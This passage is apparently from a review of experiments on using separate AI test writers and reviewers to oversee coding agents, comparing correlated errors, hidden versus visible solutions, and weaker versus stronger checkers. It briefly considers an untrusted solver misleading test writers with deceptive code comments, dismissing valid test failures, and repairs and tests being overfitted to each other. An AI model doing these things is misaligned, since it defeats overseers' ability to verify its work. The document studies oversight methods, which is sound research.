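Multiple-choice questions allow comparisons among far more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards, one with answers from 349 models and the other with answers from 71. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On the larger leaderboard, the models chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On the smaller one, the figures were 60 and 33 percent.

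Even independent models would choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models to estimate how strongly each question draws models to one wrong answer. Overlap caused by tempting options still matters for oversight, because an overseer is no better off when that is why the solver and checker make the same error.

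Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers more often than an average pair, by about 5 points on the larger leaderboard and about 13 on the smaller. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel et al., 2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after it adjusts for accuracy and takes into account the probability that a model gives to each option.

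*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) later found a similar result for judges, which are models that decide which of two answers is better. The errors of leading judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between judges from Google's Gemini family. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading judge and one with openly available weights. The open-weight judges were also less accurate, and the experiment could not identify what caused the pattern.

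The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that a group of 15 leading models were all wrong on the same 3.3 percent of questions. Under a standard statistical model, the average correlation between pairs implied only 0.1 percent. A gap remained even when only one model from each provider was included. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys, which would make every model look mistaken.

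How much two models' errors overlap depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) put it at 0.12 on 62 tasks of another kind, while several other leading models correlated at about 0.90. A correlation measured for a pair of models on one kind of task therefore can't be assumed to hold for test writing.

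Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models on programming tasks than weak ones did, contrary to the trend of better models sharing more mistakes. This was apparently because the weak models all made certain simple errors, such as choosing an algorithm too slow for large inputs. Several samples from one strong model still failed alike. The study's twelve models did not include the largest systems, so the overlap might rise again among those. The evidence for more shared mistakes among better models is fairly strong for multiple-choice questions and judging, but unsettled for code.

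### From two solutions to a solution and its tests

Nearly all of these experiments compare two attempts at the same task, but an overseer needs to know whether the tests miss the fault in the solution.

The circle mistake illustrates the difference. It seems to have caused failures on about 419 of the million random inputs, so a suite of 200 random inputs would have only about an 8 percent chance of including one. A test writer who understands the geometry perfectly but picks inputs at random would probably miss the fault, while one who thinks to try an obtuse triangle could catch it with a few tests. But if that second writer uses the circumcircle to work out the expected answer, the result is a false oracle, which passes the faulty program and rejects correct ones.

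A test writer may also catch mistakes that it would make in its own solutions. For example, it can detect that a customer was charged twice by counting the charges, even if it doesn't know how to build a payment service that prevents this. The overlap in mistakes between two solutions can therefore be higher or lower than the overlap between a solution and its tests.

Kim and colleagues studied a setup closer to test writing, using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. When the marker and another model chose the same wrong option, the answer was marked correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marker, especially those from the same company. However, the marker supplied only the expected answers and did not have to write the questions.

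In their reply, Knight and Leveson wrote that if programmers tend to make certain errors, the people who create test data are likely to make them too. They cited Shimeall and Leveson's 1988 study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

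## Experiments that hide the solution from the test writer

Two experiments from 2026 directly measure how well tests catch faults in a solution. They compare tests from an author that has not seen the solution with tests from one that has read or written it. The natural baseline is coding agents' existing practice of testing their own work as they go.

### How agents test their own work

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. Six models worked on the same issues using a simple tool for running shell commands. The instructions advised them to test edge cases but let each model decide whether, when and how to do so.

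| Model | Issues with new test files | Resolve rate | Assertions per issue with test files | Printed values per issue with test files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | too few files | too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 6.3 | 34.2 |
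| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 3.5 | 17.4 |

Models that wrote tests more often did not solve more issues. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 12 of the 500 issues, but it solved more issues than Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote them for 488.

The agents wrote about five print statements for every assertion. An assertion fails if a value differs from the expected one, whereas a print statement displays the value without specifying what it should be, so it can't pass or fail. The agent must judge the output itself, using the same understanding of the task that produced the code. More than half of the assertions required an exact value, but 15 to 20 percent checked only something basic, such as whether a result existed or had the right type.

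Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file per issue, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 466 issues where it had previously written none. Its total stayed at 359 solved issues, with 27 newly solved and 27 no longer solved. Gemini solved 5 fewer issues when asked to write test files. When told not to write them, Kimi solved 13 fewer issues and used 49 percent fewer input tokens, while DeepSeek solved 9 fewer and used 33 percent fewer tokens.

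None of these differences in solved issues is statistically significant. The data are compatible with a loss of as much as 6.4 percentage points for Kimi, so they don't show that its tests were useless. The counts also leave out other kinds of checking, such as running a project's existing tests. But an overseer learns little just from knowing that an agent wrote tests.

### When the test writer reads faulty code

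A test writer that reads a faulty program may mistake the fault for the intended behaviour. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example of the false oracle that can result. A model read a faulty function and wrote a test that expected the answer "false", while the test written from the correct version expected "true".

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in eleven older models, including GPT-4, on 470 short programming tasks. The models wrote tests from a task description, a correct or faulty program, or both. When they saw only the description, 72 percent of their tests were valid, meaning that correct code passes them. Adding a correct program raised this to only 74 percent, while adding a faulty one lowered it to 47 percent.

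The valid tests also caught fewer faults when their author had read the faulty program. Averaged over the three benchmarks, tests written from the description alone caught 69 percent of the faulty programs. Tests written from both the description and the faulty program caught 63 percent, and tests written from the faulty program alone caught 42 percent.

One result favours self-testing. When models read faulty code instead of correct code, the share of valid tests they wrote fell by 17.1 percentage points if the code came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points if they had written it themselves. This comparison measures whether the tests are valid, not whether they catch faults, and results varied widely between models.

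Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, used five newer models and faults that are harder to find. They had the models write ten solutions to each task in three benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP consist of short Python exercises, while BigCodeBench has more complex tasks that often need outside software libraries. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers in at least one, and no more than half, of the benchmark's own tests. For each task, they used only the program that failed the fewest.

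Each model wrote tests under four conditions:

- It saw only the task description.
- It saw the description and the faulty program.
- It saw only the faulty program.
- It wrote the tests in the same conversation as the solution. The researchers inserted the stored faulty program as the model's own earlier answer and then asked for tests.

The models could repair tests that failed to compile, but they could not change an expected value just because the program returned a different one. A fault counted as caught if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution, so tests with wrong expected values earned no credit.

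Tests written from the description alone caught about 25 percent of the faulty programs, compared with about 14 percent for tests written in the same conversation. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when it had seen the faulty program, compared with when it had seen only the description. The last three columns cover common prompting techniques that Konstantinou and colleagues tried as remedies.

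| Model | Description and code | Same conversation | Summarise the code first | Reason step by step | Question its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |

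Every loss in the table is statistically significant. (Konstantinou and colleagues state an average loss of 11.7 points for the same conversation, but their figures for the five models average 12.7.)

Once a model had the code, adding the description made little difference. Tests written from the code alone caught 1.9 points fewer faults than tests written from both the code and the description, and this difference was not significant for any model. The models seem to have inferred what the program should do from the code rather than from the description.

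None of the prompting techniques came close to making up the loss. Built-in reasoning did not prevent the loss either. In the same conversation, GPT-5 mini, which reasoned before answering, lost about as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which did not.

Neither the number of tests nor how much of the code they ran explains why the tests from the description did better. GPT-5 mini wrote 1,521 tests from the description and 2,086 in the same conversation, but the smaller set caught more faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it questioned its own work, nearly twice as many as from the description, but these caught fewer faults. Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was about 95 to 99 percent in every arrangement except code alone.

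The tests' expected answers, or oracles, are a more likely cause. Konstantinou and colleagues recorded how often a test's input made the faulty program and the reference solution behave differently, regardless of the answer the test expected. Models that had read the code often triggered this difference more frequently than models that had not, but their tests caught the fault less often. They seem to have chosen inputs that revealed the fault but written the wrong expected answers. This is an inference, because the researchers did not check the expected answers directly.

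Hiding the solution helped even when the task descriptions were less clear. Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the MBPP descriptions with three degraded versions. Tests written from these versions alone still caught 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code.

Even so, tests written from the description alone missed about 75 in 100 faulty programs, compared with about 86 when the test writer could see the code, a reduction of roughly 13 percent. The catch rates would be higher for ordinary faults, because the experiment excluded easy ones. But hard-to-notice faults are also the most likely to survive until release, so the low rates are still a concern. The experiment judged only faulty programs, so it gives no over-rejection rate.

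### A fresh instance against the solver's own tests

Sion and April tested whether a fresh instance would write stronger tests than the solver. They used three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements, a correct reference program, some visible tests, a hidden test suite and a set of seeded faults. They wrote one themselves, a service for documents and payments with 14 faults. To avoid relying only on faults they had designed, they had Mistral Medium 3.5 write a room-booking service with 17 faults and Qwen 3.7-Plus write an equipment-loan service with 15. Each of the 46 faults was a small edit to the reference program that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

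Claude Sonnet 5.5, the solver, wrote a program and its own tests, then revised its work for up to five rounds. Sion and April compared the solver's tests with those from four other arrangements, all starting from the same program. In the first three, a fresh instance of Sonnet wrote the tests. It was given the specification alone, the specification and the program together, or the specification first and the program only after it had finalised its first tests. The fourth followed the third's procedure but used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After reading the program, a test writer also received up to six mutants its tests had missed and could add tests to catch them.

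Sion and April ran every arrangement five times on each service. They later found that their software had failed to run some of the tests properly, so the table also gives the corrected catch rates after rescoring. The last column also uses the corrected results.

| Test writer and what it saw | Seeded faults caught | Caught after correction | False oracles | Extra tokens per run | Correct programs blocked, of 15 |
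|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver: everything | 85.1% | 85.2% | 0.6% | none | 0 |
| Fresh Sonnet: specification only | 90.6% | 93.9% | 1.9% | 67,000 | 6 |
| Fresh Sonnet: specification and program | 93.7% | 95.2% | 1.0% | 76,000 | 6 |
| Fresh Sonnet: specification, then program | 95.4% | 96.1% | 0.7% | 126,000 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5: specification, then program | 85.1% | 87.0% | 2.3% | 70,000 | 0 |

Before the main runs, the researchers registered two hypotheses. The first was that a fresh instance that saw the specification and then the program would catch more seeded faults than the solver's own tests. The fresh instance caught 95.4 percent and the solver's tests caught 85.1 percent, so the fresh instance missed about two thirds fewer faults. It did better on 11 faults, the solver did better on one, and they tied on 34. Chance alone would rarely produce such a split (p = 0.006).

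The gain varied by service. The catch rate rose from 77.1 to 92.9 percent on documents and payments, and from 84.7 to 100 percent on room booking. On equipment loans, the solver and all three arrangements with a fresh Sonnet caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

Two faults in the documents and payments service show what the solver overlooked when it wrote tests. One tied an idempotency key to a login session instead of to the user, so a customer who logged in again before retrying a payment could be charged twice. The other did the same with the marker for a user's place in a list of results. The solver's program handled both cases correctly, but its tests never covered them and so missed both faults in all five runs. The fresh instance's tests caught them six times out of ten. Sion and April had clarified these parts of the specification after a pilot, so they already knew the parts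 were difficult, which is a reason for caution about this result. That reason doesn't apply to the room-booking service, where the fresh instance also did better.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the fresh context. The fresh instance used 126,000 extra tokens per run and received feedback from mutants, but the solver had no equivalent budget for a second round of tests. The instance that saw only the specification received no mutants and still beat the solver, but it also used 67,000 extra tokens. A fairer comparison would give the solver the same number of tokens to write more tests.

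### A model from another provider

The second hypothesis was that the fresh Sonnet and GPT-5.5 would catch different numbers of faults, with no prediction about which would catch more. GPT-5.5 caught 85.1 percent, no more than the solver's own tests. The fresh Sonnet did better on thirteen faults and GPT-5.5 on none (p = 0.0005).

This result does not rule out a benefit from using a different model. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so they could not separate the effect of changing provider from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 may be worse at writing tests for these services. It also used just over half as many tokens as Sonnet under the same procedure, which may mean it did less work. Swapping the roles so that GPT-5.5 writes the programs could separate the two effects. If Sonnet still wrote the better tests, ability would be the likely explanation. If each model wrote better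 tests for the other's programs than for its own, that would suggest a benefit from using different models.

The experiment also could not show whether GPT-5.5 shared fewer of Sonnet's blind spots. Having a different model write the tests should help most with mistakes that the solver tends to make, but the hidden tests found no faults in Sonnet's programs. All the faults in the comparison came from the people or models that had designed the services, so the experiment measured only how well each test writer caught faults in general.

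### False alarms and blocked programs

In all 15 runs, the solver's final program passed both the visible and the hidden tests, so a release check in this study could only do harm, by blocking correct work. Before the correction, the fresh Sonnet that saw the specification and then the program blocked 14 of the 15 programs.

Some of these blocks came from an error in the software that ran the tests. Many tests used a standard feature that runs one test function on each input in a list. The software called these functions without any input, so they failed on every program, including the reference program. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April first counted as invalid. With the tests run properly, the fresh instance blocked 8 correct programs instead of 14.

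False oracles made up 0.7 percent of the fresh instance's tests, but its suites blocked more than half of the correct programs. GPT-5.5's suites blocked none, although 2.3 percent of its tests were false oracles. Removing every test that failed on the reference program still left two correct programs blocked, by tests that required the service to accept passwords containing characters that cannot be encoded. The specification neither requires nor forbids this, but the reference program accepts such passwords, so it passed those tests.

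The solver helped reveal the software error. In one room-booking run, it received failures from the broken tests, explained that the test functions had received no arguments, and left its program unchanged. No invalid test made a program incorrect. Letting an honest solver dispute failures is useful, but an untrusted solver could dismiss valid failures in the same way, so someone else has to settle the dispute.

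The study could not measure how often each arrangement would accept faulty work, because the solver produced none. A pilot on 20 short exercises had the same problem. The solver passed the hidden tests on 19, and the tests for the other required behaviour that the specification did not settle. The 95.4 percent catch rate therefore applies only to seeded faults, and the rate for a solver's own mistakes could be quite different. Measuring that rate would require tasks on which the solver sometimes fails.

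### Writing the tests first or hiding the code

Both experiments varied whether the test writer could see the solution. The solution already existed when the separate test writer started work, so these results aren't evidence for writing tests before code. Writing the tests first ensures that the test writer can't see the solution, but a fresh instance without access to the code can also write them afterwards.

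A single agent told to write tests first still writes both the tests and the solution. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B on 100 tasks. The agent solved 31 percent of the tasks with or without instructions to work test-first, but with them, the share of existing tests that its changes broke rose from 6.08 to 9.94 percent. When the agent was also told which existing tests its changes might affect, that share fell to 1.82 percent, though it solved only 29 percent of the tasks. Knowing which tests to run seems to have mattered more than the instruction to test first.

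The survey also covers two sets of reusable test-first instructions. An agent solved four of 14 tasks with the first set and three without it. With the second set, an agent solved seven of ten tasks, compared with eight without it. Neither comparison includes enough tasks to show an effect.

*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) is more favourable to test-driven work. It compared test-driven and ordinary ways of building 20 web applications with the model MiniMax M3. Every test-driven strategy scored higher on average than its ordinary counterpart with both agent tools. The approach worked less well when Qwen3.5 was both developer and tester, because its wrong verdicts led to unnecessary repairs and used up the feedback allowance before the agent reached the real defects. The value of test-driven work therefore depends on the quality of the tests, and it may differ when a person has written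 them in advance.

Test writers sometimes do better when they see the code. In Sion and April's study, the fresh Sonnet caught 93.7 percent of faults when it read the program from the start and 90.6 percent when it saw only the specification. The mutants may explain part of that difference, but the program it read was also correct. Tests written with sight of the patch also did better in another experiment, which compared weaker and stronger test writers. Huang and colleagues conclude that tests based on existing code are better suited to protecting mature software from later mistakes than to checking new code. An overseer checking new work doesn't know whether the code is correct, and incorrect code is the most likely to mislead the test writer.

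Sion and April's sequence, in which the test writer finalises its first tests before reading the code, is a reasonable compromise. On 27 occasions in their study, the tests that the fresh Sonnet wrote before reading the program caught faults that its later tests missed, and the reverse happened on 7. The programs it read were correct, and neither experiment tried the sequence with faulty ones.

A test writer who reads the code can also miss gaps in the specification. Sion and April deliberately left several points open in the documents and payments service, such as whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The fresh Sonnet that saw only the specification asked about this in three of five runs, and the one that saw the specification before the program asked in all five. The instance that read both from the start never asked, perhaps because the program already supplied an answer. GPT-5.5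 never asked either, even though it also began with the specification alone, so hiding the code doesn't guarantee that a model will notice the gaps.

In all these experiments, the faulty code misled test writers by accident. An untrusted solver could try to mislead them on purpose, for example with a comment that describes a defect as a requirement. Hiding the code and its comments from the test writer would block such attempts, but none of the experiments measured how well this works against deliberate deception.

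## Experiments with weaker and stronger models as test writers

A trusted test writer will often be weaker than the solver, and two studies from 2026 help show the drawbacks of this. The first varied the source of the tests while keeping the solver the same. In the second, weaker models reviewed a stronger model's work with and without test results.

### How ExecCritic separates the two jobs

ExecCritic, the system built by Tao and colleagues, fixes bugs in existing software. Its test writer receives the issue (the written bug report) and the unrepaired code, but never sees a repair. It submits a test, along with the exact command to run it and a short statement of the behaviour it checks. The statement cites evidence for that behaviour and lists other readings of the issue that the test writer rejected.

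A program called the harness runs the test on the unrepaired code and accepts it only if it fails because of the code's behaviour. A failure caused by a missing package or a mistyped file name doesn't count. The test writer has five attempts. If none succeeds, the solver gets no test for that issue.

The solver writes its first repair without any feedback, and the harness runs the admitted test on it. If the repair passes, the harness submits it immediately. If it fails, the solver sees the test's output but not the test file, and can revise the repair up to five times. The solver can't change the test, but it is allowed to submit a repair that still fails. The solver's instructions warn that the test may be incomplete, too specific or wrong.

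In the Django case with the empty list, the test supplied the list as input and expected an error, so the solver's first repair failed. The solver then extended its type check to every value except `None`, and the new repair passed.

In another case, from the documentation tool Sphinx, the solver had edited the wrong part of the program. The test output showed exactly how the program garbled a type name, and the solver found the right part within two rounds. Tao and colleagues picked both cases to illustrate success, so they don't show how often the feedback helps.

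### Results with different test writers

The solver was Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. Tao and colleagues gave it tests from several sources on SWE-bench Verified and averaged its resolve rate over three runs. They repeated this with a version of the solver they had trained further.

A test counted as valid if it failed on the unrepaired code and passed on the project's own repair (the reference repair). The harness admitted tests using only the first condition, because a new bug has no reference repair.

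| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Resolve rate, original solver | Resolve rate, trained solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | none | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| One of the official tests | not applicable | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained Qwen model lowered the original solver's resolve rate by 3.9 percentage points, while tests from OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 4.1.

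A test can lower the resolve rate only by rejecting a correct first repair that the solver then breaks. Accepting a wrong first repair can't lower the rate, because the solver would have submitted that repair anyway. A loss of 3.9 points on 500 issues therefore means that, in response to the feedback, the solver broke a correct repair on about 20 more issues than it fixed a wrong one.

The untrained test writer and the original solver were the same model, so this was not a weak model checking a strong one. The tests made the results worse even though they came from a separate run that never saw the repair. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote its own tests in a separate run, but these raised its resolve rate from 81.5 to 85.7 percent. Separation was the same in both cases, so the test writer's ability probably made the difference.

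Tao and colleagues didn't give Qwen's tests to GPT-5.6 Sol, a setup that would have been closer to using a weak trusted test writer. In their nearest comparison, the trained solver used tests from the less capable, untrained test writer and lost 3.7 points, so being the better solver did little to protect it from bad tests.

Good tests can also cover too little. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests raised its resolve rate only from 61.6 to 62.3 percent, while feedback from the official tests raised it to 73.4 percent. The median SWE-bench Pro issue has three official tests that a repair must newly pass, compared with one on SWE-bench Verified, but ExecCritic's test writer targets only one behaviour per issue. Tao and colleagues consider this mismatch a plausible explanation for the small gain, though they didn't isolate it from other differences between the benchmarks.

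### Training the test writer

A weak model can improve at writing tests. Tao and colleagues first trained Qwen to imitate 5,000 test-writing runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The share of valid tests rose from 22.2 to 39.6 percent, and training on 10,000 runs brought no further gain.

They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to write tests. The reward was zero if the submitted test passed on the unrepaired code or failed on the reference repair. For a valid test, it was 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the test separated correct from incorrect repairs in a set of up to eight. This training raised the share of valid tests to 62.2 percent, about the same as for Codex-5.3, an OpenAI coding model.

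Tao and colleagues trained the solver separately, with feedback from official tests, so the two models couldn't adapt to each other. Together, the trained solver and test writer resolved 72.6 percent of issues, 11.4 points more than the original solver without tests. The trained solver's first repairs account for 7.1 of those points, and feedback from the tests added the other 4.3.

The feedback also took extra computation, which may account for some of the 4.3 points. The solver used 13 more turns on average in the 120 runs where it revised its repair. Writing each test took a separate run of up to 60 turns.

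The test writer trained only on Python projects, and its results in other languages varied widely. It produced valid tests for 66.7 percent of issues in Rust and 58.3 percent in C++, but only 26.1 percent in C and 2.4 percent in Java. An overseer therefore can't assume that a test writer's results in one language will hold in another.

### What the first failure shows

The rule that a test must first fail on the unrepaired code is older than ExecCritic. *SWT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for writing tests from bug reports, required tests to fail before the reference repair and pass after it. It found that agents' precision doubled when they kept only repairs that made one of their own failing tests pass. Agentless, an earlier repair system, also discards tests that pass on the unrepaired code. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this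 check doesn't show that a test fails for the reported reason.

A test that fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference repair may still have nothing to do with the bug. In a Django example from *Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing* (2025), the test failed before the repair because the code hadn't imported a certain name, and passed afterwards because the repair imported it. The issue was about how Django fetches part of a query's results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that a valid test may also depend on the exact wording of a message in the reference repair. Such a test would reject a correct repair that worded the message differently.

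*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) sorts tests that fail on the unrepaired code into three kinds and illustrates them with a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy left out the brackets around certain denominators when it printed a formula, which changed the formula's meaning. One incorrect repair simplified the formula to avoid this situation but left the underlying fault in place.

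- A rigorous test required the exact correct output, so it accepted the reference repair and rejected the incorrect one.
- A lax test required only that the output differ from the known wrong output, so it accepted both.
- A misaligned test required the simplified formula, so it accepted the incorrect repair and rejected the reference one.

The study measured GPT-5 mini's resolve rate on the same issues with and without tests from four test-writing systems. Rigorous tests raised the rate by 8.5 points, lax tests left it unchanged, and misaligned tests lowered it by 3.6 points. The study separated rigorous from lax tests at the median score for how many incorrect repairs a test lets through, so the labels are relative. These effects fit Tao and colleagues' results, where most of the untrained model's tests were invalid. In *ReProAgent* (2026), generated tests also improved the results of two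 existing repair systems.

The rule helps against careless test writers because it removes empty tests and tests that would pass on any program. It helps less against a test writer that deliberately lets a defect through, since a lax test satisfies the rule. The rule also requires an earlier, faulty version of the program. For a new program, almost any test fails before the code exists, so that failure is very weak evidence that the test is good.

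### Weak reviewers with official test results

A weaker model could judge the solver's work from the available evidence instead of writing tests. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 411 recorded runs of three coding agents, using the official tests to label each result as correct or defective. The main set contains 154 runs by GPT-5.4. Of these, 101 were defective, most often because the repair left out something required. Another 59 runs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remaining 198 ended either in a correct repair or in no change to the code, so they can't show how well a reviewer catches faulty repairs.

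Six reviewer models, ranging from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, could accept a repair, reject it or answer "uncertain". One repair was supposed to make Django reject a value that was neither `True` nor `False`. It checked whether the value was in the pair `(True, False)`, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still got through. Given only the issue and the repair, Llama accepted the repair in all five votes.

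Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers organised notes on the changed code, the requirements and possible omissions, without checking whether the notes were right. In another condition, the reviewers also received the results of the official tests. The table covers 122 GPT-5.4 runs that the researchers did not use when choosing how to present this evidence.

| Reviewer | Catch rate, unchecked notes | Over-rejection, unchecked notes | Catch rate, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
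|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

A reviewer that rejected repairs at random would have equal catch and over-rejection rates. With unchecked notes, all six reviewers came close to this, with a gap of at most 10 points between the two rates. They differed in how readily they rejected repairs, but little in how well they told correct repairs from defective ones. A larger model couldn't do much better because the notes seldom had enough information to tell whether the required behaviour was present.

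The reviewer's size mattered little with the official test results for a different reason. The reviewer only had to read whether the tests had passed, and the same tests had determined the correct answer. The near-perfect scores, which Guo and colleagues present as an upper limit, therefore show that a small model can usually act on a reliable result.

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model often failed even at this. In 173 of 198 later-examined cases where it had wrongly rejected a repair, it contradicted the evidence it cited, for example by stating that tests had failed while quoting a line showing they had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend letting software act directly on a decisive test result instead of asking a small model to interpret it. Their six reviewer models came from different families and generations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

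### Generated tests in place of official ones

Official tests don't exist for new work, so Guo and colleagues built a version that doesn't need them. It rejects any run that changed no code and any repair that introduces certain errors detectable without running the program. For the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the issue and the repair, then writes a test. As in ExecCritic, the system keeps the test only if it fails on the unrepaired code because the requested behaviour is missing. The system then accepts the repair if it passes the test and rejects it otherwise. If there is no usable test, Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to accept the repair.

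The system caught 76 percent of the defective GPT-5.4 runs and 80 percent of the defective Gemini runs, but it also rejected 66 and 67 percent of the correct ones. It answered "uncertain" on some of the other correct repairs, and the published rates imply that it accepted only 4 of GPT-5.4's 32 correct repairs, along with 15 defective ones. About 79 percent of the GPT-5.4 repairs it accepted were defective, compared with 74 percent of all GPT-5.4 runs. It accepted about six Gemini repairs, and half of them were defective, compared with three quarters of all Gemini runs.

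The generated tests caused few of the wrongful rejections. Llama caused 19 of the 21 on the GPT-5.4 runs. It had to decide 85 of the 121 runs, while the tests decided only about 20. When a test failed, the repair was wrong 82 percent of the time, but when a test passed, the repair was correct only 30 percent of the time. About 30 percent of all runs that changed any code were correct, so a pass provided almost no information. Both test accuracy figures are rough because there were so few tests.

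The first-failure rule admitted two flawed generated tests for Django. One covered only part of what the issue required. It failed on the unrepaired code and passed on a defective repair, so the system accepted that repair. The other required more than the issue did and failed even on the reference repair.

### Whether the test writer should see the repair

Guo and colleagues report that tests performed worse when the test writer had not seen the repair. This seems to conflict with the finding by Konstantinou and colleagues that test writers catch fewer faults after reading faulty code. The two experiments differ in their tasks, which tests they kept and what they measured.

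Konstantinou and colleagues mostly used short, self-contained functions, where the description contains most of what a test writer needs. In a large project, the test writer also has to find the right module, set up data and call the right function, and seeing the repair helps it know where to look. Faulty code may also have been less common in Guo and colleagues' experiment. They drew their conclusion from 32 Django runs, 21 of which ended in a correct repair, whereas every program in the other experiment was faulty.

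The first-failure rule also removes some of the harm. If a repair overlooks a case, the code still handles that case as it did before. A test that treats this behaviour as correct will pass on the unrepaired code, and the rule will discard it. Konstantinou and colleagues had no earlier version to run tests on, so such tests stayed in their results. The rule doesn't help if the repair introduces a new mistake, or if the test skips the overlooked case.

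Guo and colleagues give no figures for tests written without the repair. They looked for tests biased towards the repair and found none that accepted the agent's repair but rejected the reference one. But lax tests accept both repairs, so their search would have missed such tests. Konstantinou and colleagues measured how many faults the tests caught, which is closer to what an overseer needs to know.

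*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* found, in a single experiment, both a benefit and a drawback to having the same model write the repair and the test. When GPT-5 mini wrote both in the same run, 72.3 percent of its tests were valid, 11.8 points more than when it wrote only the test. But the test and the repair were both wrong on 19.9 percent of issues, 1.87 times the rate expected if the errors had been independent. On 80 of the 166 issues it failed to resolve, its incorrect repair passed its test even though the test was valid.

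Evidence from industry supports the same conclusion. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 bugs at Google. Agents that wrote both the repair and the test produced valid tests for at least as many bugs as an agent that wrote only tests. One of the main causes of failure was overfitting the repair to the test or the test to the repair.

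Seeing the repair therefore seems to help a model write a test that runs and targets the right part of the program, but makes it less likely to notice errors in the repair. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote valid tests for 87.8 percent of issues without seeing a repair, so a strong test writer may gain little from seeing one. A weaker test writer has more to gain but may also be easier to mislead.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* proposes a compromise in which the agent writes a test before attempting a repair, then makes the test stricter by running it on deliberately flawed variants of that repair. This raised the share of issues resolved by 8 points compared with the ordinary method of writing the test and repair together, though one agent still wrote both and the extra rounds took more computation.

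### What a weaker test writer costs in practice

How much harm bad tests do depends partly on what happens after a failed test. ExecCritic's solver could revise its work or override the test, and bad tests lowered its performance by about 4 points. If a failed test blocked the repair, every misaligned test would block correct work, and the loss could be much larger. For ExecCritic's original solver, the tests began to help somewhere between 22 and 62 percent validity. Linear interpolation between those two results puts the threshold near 45 percent, but this is a rough estimate because lax tests can also count as valid.

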